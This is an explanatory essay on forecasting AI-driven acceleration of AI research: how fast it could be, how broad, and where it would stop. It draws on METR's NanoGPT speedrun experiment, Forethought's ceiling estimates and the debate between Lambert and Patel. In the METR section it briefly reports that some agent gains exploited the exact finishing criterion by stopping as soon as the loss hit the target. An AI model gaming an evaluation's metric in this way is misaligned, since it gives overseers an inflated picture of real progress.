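Many researchers expect the remaining gaps to close quickly once AI can program. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 described how AI could progress from coding to research. One thought a model that was very good at coding would be nearly as good at machine-learning research and need only "a little bit of actual work". Anthropic's experience suggests a longer delay. Claude was already writing most of the company's code when it led only about a quarter of the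 research and development, as measured by Anthropic's task catalogue.

### METR's expenditure horizon

Most benchmarks compare agents with people who have a fixed number of hours. In July 2026 METR proposed comparing them by cost. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a human would improve a piece of software by the same amount. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the human does on larger ones. The agent's costs include model usage and the chips for its experiments.

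METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than 90 seconds. The contest is a harder test than most benchmarks because people have already found the obvious improvements. It also resembles real pretraining on a tiny scale. Developers have since used Muon, an optimiser that came out of the contest, to train several very large models.

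To estimate what human progress costs, METR asked two leading contestants about six of their improvements. The six took about 140 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, which is about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from its code, then scaled those estimates up to match what the contestants had said. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 of labour at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. The real cost could be much higher, because this figure excludes most of the time contestants spent discussing ideas and all the outside research they used.

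METR then ran six models as agents, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each run had 32 GPUs and could cost up to $10,000 over five days. In most runs, between 70% and 90% of the money went to experiments.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR timed the final versions again. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest will end up with some that were fast only by chance. The other four models made real gains and had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. At $2,500 for each 1%, people would have charged $3,750 for Opus 4.8's improvement. An agent run that used its full budget cost more than twice that.

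Some of the verified gains were also less useful than they looked. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best models' ideas, but these accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The best idea was GPT-5.5's redesign of the code that feeds data to the chips, which it found by studying where the time went. Most of the others were small changes to settings. A few exploited the exact finishing criterion, for example by stopping as soon as the loss reached the target.

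The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human labour. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120 if the labour for a 1% gain cost $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it cost $10,000. The size of the verified gain does not depend on this assumption, so it is a safer figure to forecast from.

The measured horizons could be too short for two reasons. METR thinks its software let the agents waste experiments, and the starting record already included improvements by AI, which left less for the agents to find. The horizons could also be too long if developers trained their models on the speedrun. The experiment tested only agents working alone, and a contestant who used an agent for the tedious parts might have done much better than either could separately.

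### The apple-picking model

Even if an agent beats people on a $1,000 budget, a laboratory can't overcome the agent's limits by running it ten times. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree, and an agent to a cheap robot that picks quickly but can't reach the top. Ten robots of the same height would clear the low branches sooner but still couldn't reach the higher apples.

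The share of apples left on the tree is

λe^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH)

Here λ is the share that the agent can reach, H and A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and h and a are the rates at which each finds apples. Spending more on agents shrinks only the first term, while spending more on humans shrinks both.

Suppose people can find all of the improvements, and find about 10% of those remaining for each $1,000 spent. Agents can find only 40% of the improvements, but they find those five times as fast for the same money. The table shows what each would find alone.

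| Budget | Improvements found by people | Improvements found by agents |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 16% |
| $4,400 | 36% | 36% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 40% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is $4,400. A laboratory that used both agents and people would switch to people earlier, after about $2,000, because beyond that point it would get more from each additional dollar by spending it on people.

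Under Jones's law, better AI raises the rate of research for as long as laboratories use it, but in the apple-picking model a new agent causes a single jump, after which people continue at their old proportional rate. Under this model, a forecaster who measured speed just after a release would therefore overestimate the later rate. The jumps might be hard to see, because laboratories release models every few months and each human discovery can bring more improvements within the agents' reach.

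A loop can still sustain itself in this model if each generation of agents finds enough ways to improve the next one. For Cunningham and Shetty, this means that each doubling of the agents' time horizon has to produce more than one doubling in the next generation. Whether it does depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain. They suspect that pretraining has few, because testing whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive. Prompts and the software around a model are easier to improve by trial and error.

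The evidence from early 2026 fits the model well. Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small model's training over two days. It kept around 20, which together cut the training time by about 11%, though Karpathy didn't consider them groundbreaking research. Two changes that AI contributed to the NanoGPT speedrun saved about 1% each, compared with 21% for Muon, which people invented. In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) found the same pattern more widely. Agents could usually either do a task for less than a person would charge or not do it at all.

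How high the agents can reach is much less certain, and it is changing. Cunningham and Shetty's estimates for March 2026 range from a week to a month of professional work. They also quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had helped solve about fifty of Paul Erdős's problems, mostly the easiest, and that about six hundred were left. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. That conjecture about prime numbers dates from 1859 and was not low-hanging fruit. A forecaster can use the model to understand why a given agent stalls, but its successor may not stall at the same height.

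### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could get better at every part of AI research without becoming equally useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities and give a separate condition for each to accelerate.

Algorithmic efficiency then accelerates by itself if

s + np > 1

When efficiency rises by 1%, the amount of efficiency that researchers add each month changes by s%, which is normally less than 1% because ideas become harder to find. The same 1% rise in efficiency raises the narrow capability by p%. When the narrow capability rises by 1%, the amount of efficiency added each month rises by n%. Broad capability does not appear in the condition, so AI research could take off while every other use of AI improved at its usual pace.

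For the broad capability to accelerate too, the condition is

s + np + q > 1

where q is the percentage change in the pass-through to broad capability when efficiency rises by 1%. If that pass-through is constant, q is zero and both capabilities accelerate together. If it falls quickly enough, only the algorithms do. Suppose s + np is 1.2 and q is −0.3. Every time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by 15%, but the pass-through to broad capability falls by 19%. Broad capability therefore grows about 7% more slowly after each doubling, even though the research behind it is speeding up.

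A steady pass-through can also mean small gains. If it is low but constant, broad capability accelerates from a very low rate and might have little noticeable effect on the economy for some time.

Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that pass-through to general ability stays roughly constant. ECI has risen by about the same number of points for each tenfold increase in training compute, over many orders of magnitude. But this trend comes from adding compute, and better algorithms might behave differently. ECI also reflects the abilities that benchmarks measure, which may not be the broad abilities in the model. A shortage of data could lower the pass-through to practical skills just when AI became very good at optimising algorithms.

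Narrow progress might also become broad. An AI trying to raise a benchmark score could discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning while in use. Either would help in fields where data is scarce.

### Evidence from outside AI research

ECI provides the most systematic evidence that gains are broad. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes it as a combination of 37 benchmarks. Epoch AI can summarise them with one number because models that do well on some of them tend to do well on the others. This correlation is evidence against the idea that each skill improves separately. However, the method assumes that each model has a single underlying ability, so it cannot show that there are two. Newer models also have more compute, more data and better algorithms than older ones, so the correlation doesn't show what better algorithms would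 do alone.

Analysts can easily see a gap between narrow and broad progress that the data don't support. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be about four months ahead of trend on Anthropic's version of the index but on trend on Epoch AI's. Todd guessed that Anthropic's version gave more weight to coding by agents. A reader then pointed out that the supposed Epoch AI score was converted from Anthropic's figure, so the two scores were not separate measurements of the model.

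Results in particular fields are more varied. Progress has been fastest in mathematics. Alpöge's proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). AI forecasting has also improved quickly. In Ben Wilson's comparison for the forecasting site Metaculus, which covered questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters scored only 0.26 points a question more than a team of the ten best AI systems, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

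In biology, AI's results depend on the task. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, gave an unreleased OpenAI model a test of practical questions about virology methods. The model scored 52%, more than any of the human specialists who had taken the test. In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues found that AI help made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, and experts might have gained more from them than novices did. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer practical help from test scores.

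In a study published in September 2026, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with 25% who said it had shrunk. We would expect a growing backlog if AI sped up thinking and reading more than experiments. It could also mean that scientists now write down ideas they would once have dismissed, in which case some of the backlog is worth little.

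The gains are even less visible in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This result reflects how slowly companies adopt technology more than what the models can do. Adoption speed matters as much as model ability when forecasting economic impact.

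### Ease of checking as the explanation

The fields where AI has advanced furthest mostly have cheap and reliable ways to check an answer. During reinforcement learning, a laboratory can use these checks to reward millions of correct answers without paying people to read them. After training, an agent can use them to test its own attempts and discard the bad ones. The proof checker Lean serves both purposes in mathematics, as automated tests do in programming.

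Forecasting fits this explanation because developers can train models on old questions with known answers, provided that the models have not seen the outcomes. They don't have to wait a year to check a forecast about next year. Biology fits too, since a program can mark a virology test immediately, while someone who grows cells has to wait for them and may never find out which step went wrong.

If this explanation is right, gains within AI research should be uneven too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with speeding up finished models, which a laboratory can measure in minutes, than with designing new architectures, which it can judge only after expensive training. A long acceleration may depend most on better architectures.

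Agents can still do badly on tasks that are easy to check. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2026) tested agents on medical imaging competitions, which have clear scores, like the Kaggle tasks in MLE-bench. Agents using GPT-5, Gemini and Claude mostly finished below all the human experts, partly because they lacked knowledge of the field. At about the same time, other agents were winning medals in more than 40% of the Kaggle competitions. The low pass rates on complex debugging problems are another example, since it is usually easy to tell whether a bug is gone.

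Ease of checking is hard to separate from other explanations. Mathematics and programming also have huge amounts of training text, need no physical equipment, and attract a great deal of effort from AI companies. Laboratory biology differs in all these ways. Researchers would need to compare tasks that are equally easy to check but have very different amounts of training data, or tasks with similar amounts of data that differ in how easy they are to check, to find out which difference matters. The medical-imaging result is a start, and it suggests that data and specialist knowledge matter separately.

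Ease of checking also distorts the evidence, because benchmarks are made up of tasks that are easy to check. An index built from 37 benchmarks could rise steadily while abilities that are hard to score barely changed. A forecaster who wants to know about those abilities has to do the harder work of checking them.

### A panel of tasks that are hard to check

A direct test of generality would track pass-through on a fixed panel of such tasks. The panel could include planning an experiment that a laboratory then carries out, finding out why a factory process fails, or choosing which of several research projects to fund. The tasks would have to stay secret, and developers would have to agree not to train on anything similar, because otherwise the panel would measure how well they had prepared for it.

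Every model should get the same tasks and the same budget. Experts should mark the answers without knowing which came from people, and should re-mark some old answers each time in case their standards have changed. When results take months to appear, as with choosing research projects, they should also record what happened.

Suppose a laboratory trains two models with the same compute, but one uses algorithms ten times as efficient as the other's. Success on tasks from AI research rises from 40% to 60%, and success on the panel rises from 40% to 46%. Percentages become harder to raise near 100%, so it is better to compare log-odds. These rise by 0.81 and 0.25, so pass-through to the panel is about 30% of pass-through to AI research.

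Outsiders rarely know how much compute went into a model. They can still compare gains on the two sets of tasks across successive releases, although the ratio will then reflect extra compute as well as better algorithms.

The main obstacle is the expert time that marking takes. At 20 hours per answer, marking a panel of 200 tasks would take 4,000 hours for each model. Even then, if models pass about half the tasks, the standard error on the difference between two models would be about 5 percentage points, so the six-point gain in the example could be chance. Giving partial credit, as PaperBench does, and comparing models task by task would both make each answer more informative.

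The trend in the ratio matters more than any single value. If the ratio stays near 30% over several generations, a forecaster can expect broad abilities to accelerate when AI research does, though with smaller gains. If it keeps falling while AI research speeds up, the acceleration is becoming narrower, and the forecaster should not assume that progress in medicine or the economy will follow the same curve as progress in algorithms.

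## Estimating where the gains would stop

The gains will stop somewhere, however widely they apply. A laboratory may run out of ways to speed up one piece of code, improve one kind of model, or get more out of its chips, and physics eventually limits the chips too. These limits are many orders of magnitude apart, so a forecaster who confuses them will badly misjudge how long an acceleration could last.

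| Limit | How to estimate it | Rough size, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| One component | Compare it with the best the hardware allows | 0.3 for code that runs at 50% of hardware efficiency |
| One research approach | Watch how fast research gets harder | No good estimate |
| All software at fixed compute | Compare AI training with human learning, then add possible gains beyond it | 6 to 16 |
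| Software, chips and energy together | Add the physics of computing and the energy supply | 23 to 32 |

The ceiling, as defined at the start, is the limit at fixed compute. The limits on a component or an approach matter because progress may stall there first. The physical limit matters because better chips would let progress continue after software stops improving.

### Components and growth spurts

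Components are the easiest case because engineers know what perfect performance would be. They can measure how close a kernel comes to the maximum number of operations its chip can do each second, so they know that a kernel running at 50% of that maximum can at most double in speed.

How much this limits the whole system depends on where the component fits in. Faster kernels speed up nearly every operation in a training run, so their small gain multiplies with whatever else the laboratory improves. Other components are separate steps whose costs add up. Cunningham and colleagues write the overall efficiency A of two such steps as

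1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the two steps use the same amount of resources at first, a 1% gain in A₂ raises A by 0.5%. After A₂ has improved tenfold, another 1% gain raises A by only 0.09%. A growth spurt can therefore end while A₂ still has plenty of room to improve. It can also end because A₂ reaches its own limit.

When the total cost is the sum of several steps, the expensive step with the least room for improvement largely determines how far the total can fall. Suppose three steps account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the cost, and researchers could make them 2, 10 and 1,000 times cheaper, respectively. The total would fall to about 28% of its original level, only a 3.6-fold gain.

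Gains from better training data may have a low limit of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that better filtering of pretraining text gives a one-time boost, whereas laboratories could keep producing new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, perhaps using AI to design them. Better data accounted for most of the efficiency gains that Patel and Han measured in small training runs. If much of that came from filtering, past rates of progress overstate the gains that remain.

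### The limit of a research approach

The current approach to AI is to pretrain a transformer on text and then apply reinforcement learning. At some point that approach may have little more to give, and someone will have to invent a different one. Burtsev models this with a frontier X. Research productivity at capability x, relative to where it started, is

f(x) = (1 − x/X)^β

The rate at which research gets harder is then σ = β/(X − x), which grows without limit as x approaches X. Burtsev's reproduction number R is the gain from AI help that reaches the next model, divided by σ. As long as that gain stays finite, R falls to zero near the frontier, so no loop can keep amplifying itself until it reaches X. If X is 1, β is 2 and the gain from AI help is 6, R starts at 3 and falls to 1 when a third of the distance remains.

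In Burtsev's illustrative simulations, stronger feedback changes when AI approaches the frontier without moving the frontier. The time AI takes to go from 50% to 80% of the way to the frontier falls from 72 years without feedback to less than half a year with the strongest feedback. A feedback loop can therefore be very fast but short-lived.

This result applies to a single approach. A new architecture or training method could move X outwards, which would make research easier again and might lift R back above 1. Progress could then come in several bursts separated by slow periods. So forecasters can't conclude from a slowdown that AI is near its final ceiling.

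Progress could stall if today's methods are not enough to go further and today's AI cannot invent better ones. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, raised this possibility in a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted in September 2026. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news report, O'Neill compared AI progress to Moore's law, whose smooth curve depended on many separate inventions. His example of such an invention in AI was GPT. While DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games, Alec Radford at OpenAI tried predicting the next token of text, a choice that nobody could have reached by optimising an existing measure.

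Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a nearer limit in the same discussion. A base model will eventually saturate if a laboratory keeps training it, which is why laboratories pretrain new ones. Still, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the published version of the discussion, has the subtitle "We're nowhere near the ceiling."

### Whether better algorithms need more chips

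A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might run out of useful software improvements even while new ideas were plentiful. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past algorithmic gains grow with the scale of training. Cunningham and colleagues show what this could mean in an extreme case, where capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as

C = min(A, T) · T

Suppose T is 100. Improving the algorithms from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving them again to 1,000 leaves C at 10,000, because there isn't enough compute to use them. If the laboratory then doubles its compute to 200, C quadruples to 40,000, because the extra chips also let it use more of the improvement in algorithms. With fixed chips, C can't exceed T², however good the AI researchers are.

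Cunningham and colleagues also give the best argument against taking this case literally. Laboratories may have found algorithms that work at large scale because they were scaling up. They had little reason to look for methods that would get more out of small training runs, and no reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than they would ever have, which they couldn't have tested. A laboratory that knew its supply of chips was fixed would look for different methods, as university researchers with small budgets already do, and so would an AI told to work within the same limit.

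There is some evidence that software can improve a great deal at a fixed scale. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun have made training about 30 times faster on the same eight chips since May 2024. Patel and Han found a 44-fold gain over six years at a fixed, small amount of training compute. Neither example settles where the gains would stop. The speedrun measures how quickly people can reach an old result, whereas the ceiling depends on how much better a result the same chips could produce. Researchers also had a rapidly growing supply of chips for testing the methods in Patel and Han's comparison.

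An estimate of the ceiling depends on whether the gains come from reaching the same ability with less compute or from reaching greater ability with the same compute. The first kind has a firm limit, since a pocket calculator will never perform as well as a top human expert. There may be far more room to raise ability on a large, fixed stock of chips.

### Why a floor on loss is not a ceiling on ability

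Pretraining loss can't fall below the term E in the scaling law, but we can't use E to estimate where gains in ability would stop, because a small drop in average loss can come with a large gain in ability. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token proof contains the key idea. If a model's probability for that token rises from 1% to 90%, the model goes from almost never finding the key step to nearly always finding it, but its average loss on the proof falls by only 0.0045.

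Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between loss and capability, because it rewards correct answers rather than likely ones. A model could therefore keep getting more capable with its loss close to E, much as o3 far outscored GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Loss could also fall without making models more capable. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, points out that scaling laws predict a falling loss but not whether the resulting models will be more valuable.

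### How Forethought reached 6 to 16 orders of magnitude

The most detailed estimate of the ceiling at fixed compute is in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. They start from the first AI system that can do all AI research and ask how much more efficient its training could become. Human learning is a reference point because people become experts with far less computation than AI systems use.

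They estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. They assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28 operations, and that the trained system accomplishes as much per operation as a human expert. On these figures, its training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Since both numbers are uncertain, they give a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

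Human learning isn't perfect either, so Davidson and Houlden then list ways to improve on it.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data for a learner the size of a brain | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| More of the data on the relevant subject | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
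| Changes like those that make some people more able than others | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Total | | 4 to 14 |

The largest entry comes from applying the Chinchilla scaling law to the brain. Under this law, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens of data per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but, at one piece of data a second, takes in only about 10^9 pieces in 30 years, about two million times too few. If brains followed this law, a smaller learner with more data could match a brain while using four or five orders of magnitude less computation. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that brains may scale quite differently.

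The entries for algorithms are more speculative. Signals travel slowly through the brain, and each synapse learns only from its neighbours, whereas a training program can adjust every parameter of a network at once. The genome holds only about 10^9 bits of instructions, which limits the complexity of the brain's learning algorithm. Copies of an AI might also share internal states directly, while people have to put their thoughts into words.

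Davidson and Houlden considered 14 orders of magnitude extremely high and suspected that some of the gains overlapped, so they cut the top of the range to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders needed to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16.

The estimate depends heavily on the compute used to train the first automated researcher. An earlier Forethought note assumed 10^29 operations and estimated room for 9 to 15 orders of magnitude of improvement, which is the source of the commonly quoted figure of 12. Anthropic's chief architect has written that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. If a model trained with 10^26 operations were the first to automate AI research, it would have used only two orders of magnitude more compute than human learning does. The remaining room would then be 6 to 12 orders of magnitude, because earlier software progress would already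 have used up some of it.

### Objections to the range

The estimates of gains beyond human learning come mostly from interviews. Davidson asked people with relevant expertise how AI could learn more efficiently than a brain and how large each gain might be, and reviewers then looked over the results. Critics replied that this doesn't justify estimating the gain from a better learning algorithm as narrowly as 3 to 30 times, since the known laws of physics hardly rule out 300 or three million. They also worried that readers would take the detail of the model built around these guesses as evidence that the guesses were right.

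Davidson conceded much of this. He acknowledged that the entry for a better learning algorithm was a catch-all for other possible improvements and was especially poorly grounded. He also agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic outcomes more likely. But he maintained that he had learned something from the exercise, because the interviews could have turned up no large improvements and instead turned up several.

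The top of the range is the weakest part. The paper originally gave the sum of the high figures as 12, until a reader pointed out that it is 14. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the limit of 10, so that limit is a judgement about plausibility rather than a result of the calculation.

Past gains don't narrow the range much. Forethought noted that the largest well-documented gain in training efficiency was about two orders of magnitude, for models at the level of GPT-2. A more recent figure, 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, is nearly three orders of magnitude. But both figures measure how much more efficiently an old result can be reproduced, and Davidson accepted that they are weak evidence about how much better results could get. One critic pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out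 far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas much of the estimated room for software improvement lies beyond the level of the human brain.

Other researchers think the range is too high. Forethought cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. At a speed of 5, using the rates from the worked example at the start, software would take 5 months to improve by one order of magnitude, two and a half years to improve by 6, and almost seven years to improve by 16. A forecaster who uses Forethought's range, as its own simulations do, should therefore allow for outcomes well above or below it.

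### Adding chips and energy

If AI also improves chips and builds more of them, progress can continue after software reaches its ceiling. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far. Current chip technology could become about 200 times as energy-efficient, or roughly two orders of magnitude. Further gains are limited by Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At about ten erasures per operation, a chip could do at most 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today, a total gain of a little over six orders of magnitude. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, might allow more if engineers can build them.

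The number of chips depends on energy. AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought made the estimate in 2025. That share could grow about a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could supply around 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. Together, these increases would add about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output from space would add nine more.

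| What AI improves | Total room, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | About 12 |
| Software and chip technology | About 18 |
| Software, chip technology and chip production on Earth | About 23 |
| The same, with all the sun's energy | About 32 |

Davidson and colleagues convert these figures into jumps in capability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each of which has taken about three orders of magnitude of effective compute. If that continued, 12 orders of magnitude of software progress would produce about four more jumps, and better chip technology about two more. They consider it fairly plausible that a software explosion would slow after about three orders of magnitude, and that AI progress would then speed up again, gradually at first, as AI starts to improve and build chips.

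A shortage of data centres could limit AI long before physics does. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Burtsev simulates a case in which the world has twice the computing power it needs to reach one capability threshold, but the next threshold requires a hundred times as much as the first. Software progress then stalls between the two until new data centres are built. The stall would look like a ceiling on a graph of AI capabilities, but it would end when the data centres opened.

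### Why early data don't reveal a ceiling

It might seem safer to watch for a slowdown than to guess at brains and learning algorithms. The trouble is that a slowdown can come very late. The simplest model of growth towards a limit is logistic growth, where

growth rate = g(1 − x/K)

Here x is the current size, K is the limit and g is the growth rate without a limit. Suppose x has grown from 1 to 5. The growth rate is now 95% of g if the limit is 100, and 99.5% of g if the limit is 1,000. If g means tripling every year, software would improve 2.84-fold a year with the lower limit and 2.98-fold with the higher one. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to tenfold, for the whole software stack, so nobody could tell these cases apart.

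The growth rate falls by a tenth only when x reaches a tenth of the limit. At the normal pace, it takes another two years to fall to half of g. At a speed of 5, the same fall takes less than five months, which may be too short to train and study more than one new generation of models.

Progress slows earlier in Forethought's own model, which assumes that the returns to research, r, fall by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency and reach zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, Forethought's central estimate, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. With a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, acceleration would end after efficiency had risen about 70-fold, although progress would continue for much longer.

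Even in this model, early progress gives little indication of how far away the ceiling is. After an eightfold gain, each doubling would take 0.4% less time than the last if the ceiling were 6 orders of magnitude away, and 2.4% less if it were 16 orders away. Estimates of r are far too rough to detect a difference that small.

### Lambert's case for an early slowdown

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, expects progress to slow because building a leading model keeps getting more complicated. In a March 2026 essay, he accepts that AI is improving AI but argues that friction will make the long-run trend closer to linear than exponential. "The bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential," he writes. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, and he sees a series of them in larger models, then reasoning models, and now AI help with the whole process of building models.

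Lambert describes three kinds of friction:

- AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a test loss, but leading researchers have to make many ideas work together without damaging the model elsewhere. In his experience, over 90% of the difficulty in later training is in the last 1% to 3% of performance.
- More agents bring less and less, because similar models propose similar solutions. People also run out of tasks to give them. Many researchers can use 3 or 4 agents well, but few could think of 300 tasks a day.
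- Laboratories have limited computing power, and people will still decide who gets it. No company is likely to hand over billions of dollars' worth of chips for AI to experiment with unsupervised.

Limits on coordinating agents and on computing power would slow progress without lowering the ceiling. A laboratory that can't coordinate 10,000 agents, for example, would take longer to find the same improvements. Lambert's stronger argument, a concern O'Neill shares, is that agents may improve the current approach without finding the next one. If so, progress would stop at the limit of the current approach, even if another approach could go further.

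Some of these frictions have already eased. Lambert's *Where I stand on RSI*, published in September 2026, describes thousands of agents working fairly productively at OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies have clearly found more for agents to do, though this doesn't directly contradict the original essay, because those agents are spread across many employees. A reader of that essay argued that better models would also produce better training data, especially in mathematics, which would offset the growing complexity.

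In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Automated research would then squeeze so much progress into one year that AI would equal the best experts in every field by 2030. His view changed partly because AI had advanced so quickly in fields where answers are easy to check. He accepts that models have serious weaknesses. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has long argued that their poor ability to learn on the job makes them less productive.

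The two agree about engineering. Lambert's *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) predicts that models will be superhuman at programming large groups of chips within a few years. He writes that this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". They disagree about where new approaches come from. If researchers mostly find them by trying many things, easier experiments should help them find the next one sooner. If new approaches depend on rare insights about what to try, faster engineering would mainly help laboratories finish exploring the current approach. But in his introduction to *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026), a podcast with Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain, Lambert wrote that both of them had "so much uncertainty" about where AI was heading.

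### Signs that a ceiling is close

No single measurement would show that a ceiling is near, but several together could make it likely.

- **Each doubling takes more effort.** The research needed to double efficiency should rise over several generations of models, and rise faster than before. One slow generation could simply be a failed training run.
- **People and agents stall together.** In METR's NanoGPT experiment, agents levelled off while people went on finding improvements, so the agents had reached their own limit and not the software's.
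- **Laboratories converge.** Teams working separately should end up with similar efficiency if little is left to find. They haven't yet, since Magic's roughly fiftyfold saving in compute suggests that many developers still have well over an order of magnitude available.
- **New algorithms help only in larger runs.** If improvements keep failing at the scale a laboratory can afford but work at a larger one, it is close to the ceiling for its chips. Software progress should pick up again when more chips arrive.
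- **Gains come from fewer places.** Researchers may find that most components are near their limits and that nearly all recent progress comes from one or two others. Overall progress will then slow sharply when those run out, unless someone finds a new approach.
- **Ability levels off along with loss.** A flat loss is not enough, since reinforcement learning can still raise ability. Scores on hard tasks should stop rising too, including tasks that no benchmark has yet saturated.

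## Testing whether the three can be separated, and combining them in one forecast

To estimate the chance that AI progress will be fast, broad and long-lasting, a forecaster might simply multiply three probabilities, one each for speed, generality and ceiling. That is correct only if the three are independent, a word that people use in at least three senses:

- **Meaning.** It makes sense to ask about one quantity without asking about the other.
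- **Data.** Researchers can estimate the two from separate evidence, so a mistake in one estimate doesn't carry over to the other.
- **Change.** One quantity can change while the other stays the same.

Defining speed, generality and ceiling differently isn't enough to justify multiplying their probabilities together. If two of the estimates rely on the same uncertain number, a forecast has to treat them as linked, even if the quantities don't affect each other.

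| Pair | Different meaning? | Separate data? | Can one change alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and generality | Yes outside AI research, only partly within it | Partly | Yes outside AI research |
| Speed and ceiling | Yes | No, for the trend in speed | Speed can, but the ceiling affects speed |
| Generality and ceiling | Yes, if the forecaster names the ability | Mostly | Unclear |

Speed and generality overlap within AI research, because a laboratory can't speed up much if AI helps with only a few of its tasks. Outside AI research they are clearly different. In Cunningham and colleagues' model of narrow and broad capabilities, algorithmic progress can accelerate while every other use of AI improves at its usual pace. Separate data on speed and generality are harder to find. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single ability score, so a forecaster who used it for both quantities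 would count any faster rise as a broad one. Measuring speed by pretraining loss and general ability by the index would help, since these measures can diverge as much as they did for GPT-4o and o3.

Speed is a rate and the ceiling is a distance. Faster research doesn't move the ceiling, but a nearby ceiling slows research down, so estimates of the two are linked. Forethought first put the returns to research, r, at 1.7. It then assumed that r falls steadily to zero at a ceiling about 10 orders of magnitude away, and allowed for three orders of magnitude of progress before AI takes over the research, which reduced r to 1.2. The same adjustment would give 0.85 if the ceiling were 6 orders of magnitude away and 1.4 if it were 16. Acceleration sustains itself only if r is above 1, so a forecast of whether it will do so depends partly on a guess about the ceiling.

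Generality and ceiling differ in meaning as long as the forecaster says which ability the ceiling applies to, because mathematics and medical diagnosis may have different limits. The data are mostly separate too, since forecasters estimate generality from benchmarks and the ceiling from human learning. It is less clear whether one could change without the other, because if someone found an algorithm that learned well from very few examples, a forecaster would have to raise both estimates.

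### Why an explosion needs two kinds of progress

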